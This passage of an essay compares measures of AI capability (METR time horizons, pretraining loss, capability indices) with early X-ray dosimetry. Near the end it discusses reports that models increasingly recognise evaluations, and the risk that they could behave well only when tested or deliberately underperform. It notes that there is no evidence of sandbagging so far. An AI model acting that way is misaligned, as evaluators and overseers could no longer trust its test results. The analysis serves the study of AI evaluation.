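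Equal ratios of time are also not equal steps in difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI suggested that GPT-5, whose horizon it put at around three hours, could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Holzknecht's chromoradiometer had a similar fault, since equal doses did not produce equal changes in colour.

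The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how this uncertainty affects the results. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore a more reliable guide to the rate of progress than to whether a given model can do five-hour tasks. Many X-ray meters were likewise better at showing that a dose had doubled than at showing how large it was.

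METR is also running out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capability. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR needs harder tasks for the same reason Kienböck needed a slow photographic paper. But a new task that lasts weeks is expensive, because someone has to spend weeks doing it.

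### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss over $n$ tokens is

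$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's record, with losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

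Loss is precise because it averages over many predictions and needs no human marker. That precision let Cotra and Denain (2026) fit a clear change of slope to 13 of OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The explanation is less clear. AI may have started to speed up its own development, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Both accounts predict a sudden fall. Data from other developers would help distinguish them, because a delay at OpenAI should not affect other developers' figures.

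Nobody can tell directly from a model's loss what it can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers have to find that out afterwards, just as doctors had to compare each meter's readings with the X-rays' effect on skin.

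Two developers' figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to how well their models predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 225. The loss per token is 0.90 if the software divides the passage into 250 tokens, but 0.75 if it divides it into 300, even though the prediction is the same. Researchers can correct for this, but developers also test on different text, usually their own private code. Their losses therefore resemble the 35 "sector units" of Seitz and Wintz, which meant little outside Erlangen.

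The largest omission is the training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
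| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Epoch's scale are 22 points apart, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 that defines the scale. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but only the third-highest score. Loss is a fair way to compare capability only between models with similar later training, just as pastilles could compare X-ray doses only when the hardness of the rays was constant.

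Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that, across 19 models anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a constant loss. This is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That assumption is doubtful, since developers under such a limit would put more effort into improving models without lowering their loss.

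### Work towards common methods

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he objected to loss as the sole basis for a limit. He argued that developers could shift the loss by changing the training data or the test format, or might turn to reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous. He proposed combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposed sharing data with OpenAI and others.

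Governments have also begun to work on methods. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) issued technical guidance on gaps in the evaluation of advanced models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The American government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards. Under a White House accord of September 2026, leading companies agreed to develop standards and best practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a discussion of loss could contribute to these.

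None of this has produced a common unit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists measuring AI risk as an open research problem and describes current methods as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

In a small exercise by Epoch AI, three AI models estimated how many hours of work went into each change to a piece of software. They ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Any one model's estimates could have been used to compare two programmers' efforts. However, the models' hours were different units, so comparing estimates across models would require a common reference.

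Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to shared methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping competitors. Other researchers cannot repeat the assessment without that evidence, just as other doctors could not make Holzknecht's blocks without his recipe.

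### How AI differs from an X-ray beam

Every ionization chamber responded to the same physical effect, so when the British and American standards disagreed in 1931, Taylor and Binks could look for a fault. They found one in the size of a hole. AI capability, however, may not be a single quantity. If two benchmarks disagree, both may be right because they test different abilities.

Epoch AI ran into this problem when it asked whether AI progress had accelerated. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration around the time developers introduced models trained to reason at length. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress. Epoch suggested that developers had not focused recent training on such conditions. A better instrument could not settle which measure gave the true rate, because each measured something slightly different.

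Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is some evidence for a common factor and is why Epoch can describe each model with a single number. Ivanov's formula, which uses only loss and release date, accounted for 90% of the variation in index scores. But newer models are usually larger and better trained, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities were separate. Developers also train for many of the same skills. The correlations make an index useful for following general progress, but they are weak evidence that it measures one thing.

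Capability also can't be added or multiplied like a physical quantity. Perrier's paper notes that lengths add and masses combine. An X-ray beam that runs for twice as long frees twice as much charge, so a doctor can halve the dose by halving the time. But two models with one-hour time horizons do not combine into a model with a two-hour horizon, and a score of 160 on Epoch's index does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

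An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike an X-ray tube, which behaves the same whether or not a chamber is in the beam. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. In a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, described in METR's *Notes*, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

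That ability threatens alignment tests most directly, because a model could behave well only when it suspected it was being tested. It could also make a capability score too low, if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. The two findings show that models can often recognise tests, but they aren't evidence that models have deliberately lowered their capability scores. Evaluators still need to rule that out, which physicists never had to do with an X-ray tube.

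The choice of measure can change what developers build. If a limit depends on loss, developers have a reason to keep the reported loss high while making the model more useful. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still have any level of capability. Heat, daylight and bad chamber walls caused errors in early X-ray meters, and better designs could reduce them. But developers who gain from a particular reading on an AI measure may look for new ways around each improvement.

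AI evaluators do have one large advantage, which is that several laboratories can test exact copies of the same model at the same time, and test it again a year later if the developer keeps it available. No two gas tubes were alike, so Taylor had to carry his chamber across the Atlantic to compare measurements. Evaluators can also change the software around the model, the number of attempts or the marking method, one at a time, to see which accounts for a disagreement. Seitz and Wintz tried to isolate causes in this way, but they could never use two identical patients.

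The last of Bragg's three tasks, relating the reading to its effects, may be the hardest. Doctors could see the injury they wanted to avoid, and even Mutscheller's poorly supported limit was a fraction of a dose known to redden skin. AI evaluators have few such reference points, partly because they are trying to prevent some of the harms from ever happening. After testing Mythos 5, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on tests with no upper bound, earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and added that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information.
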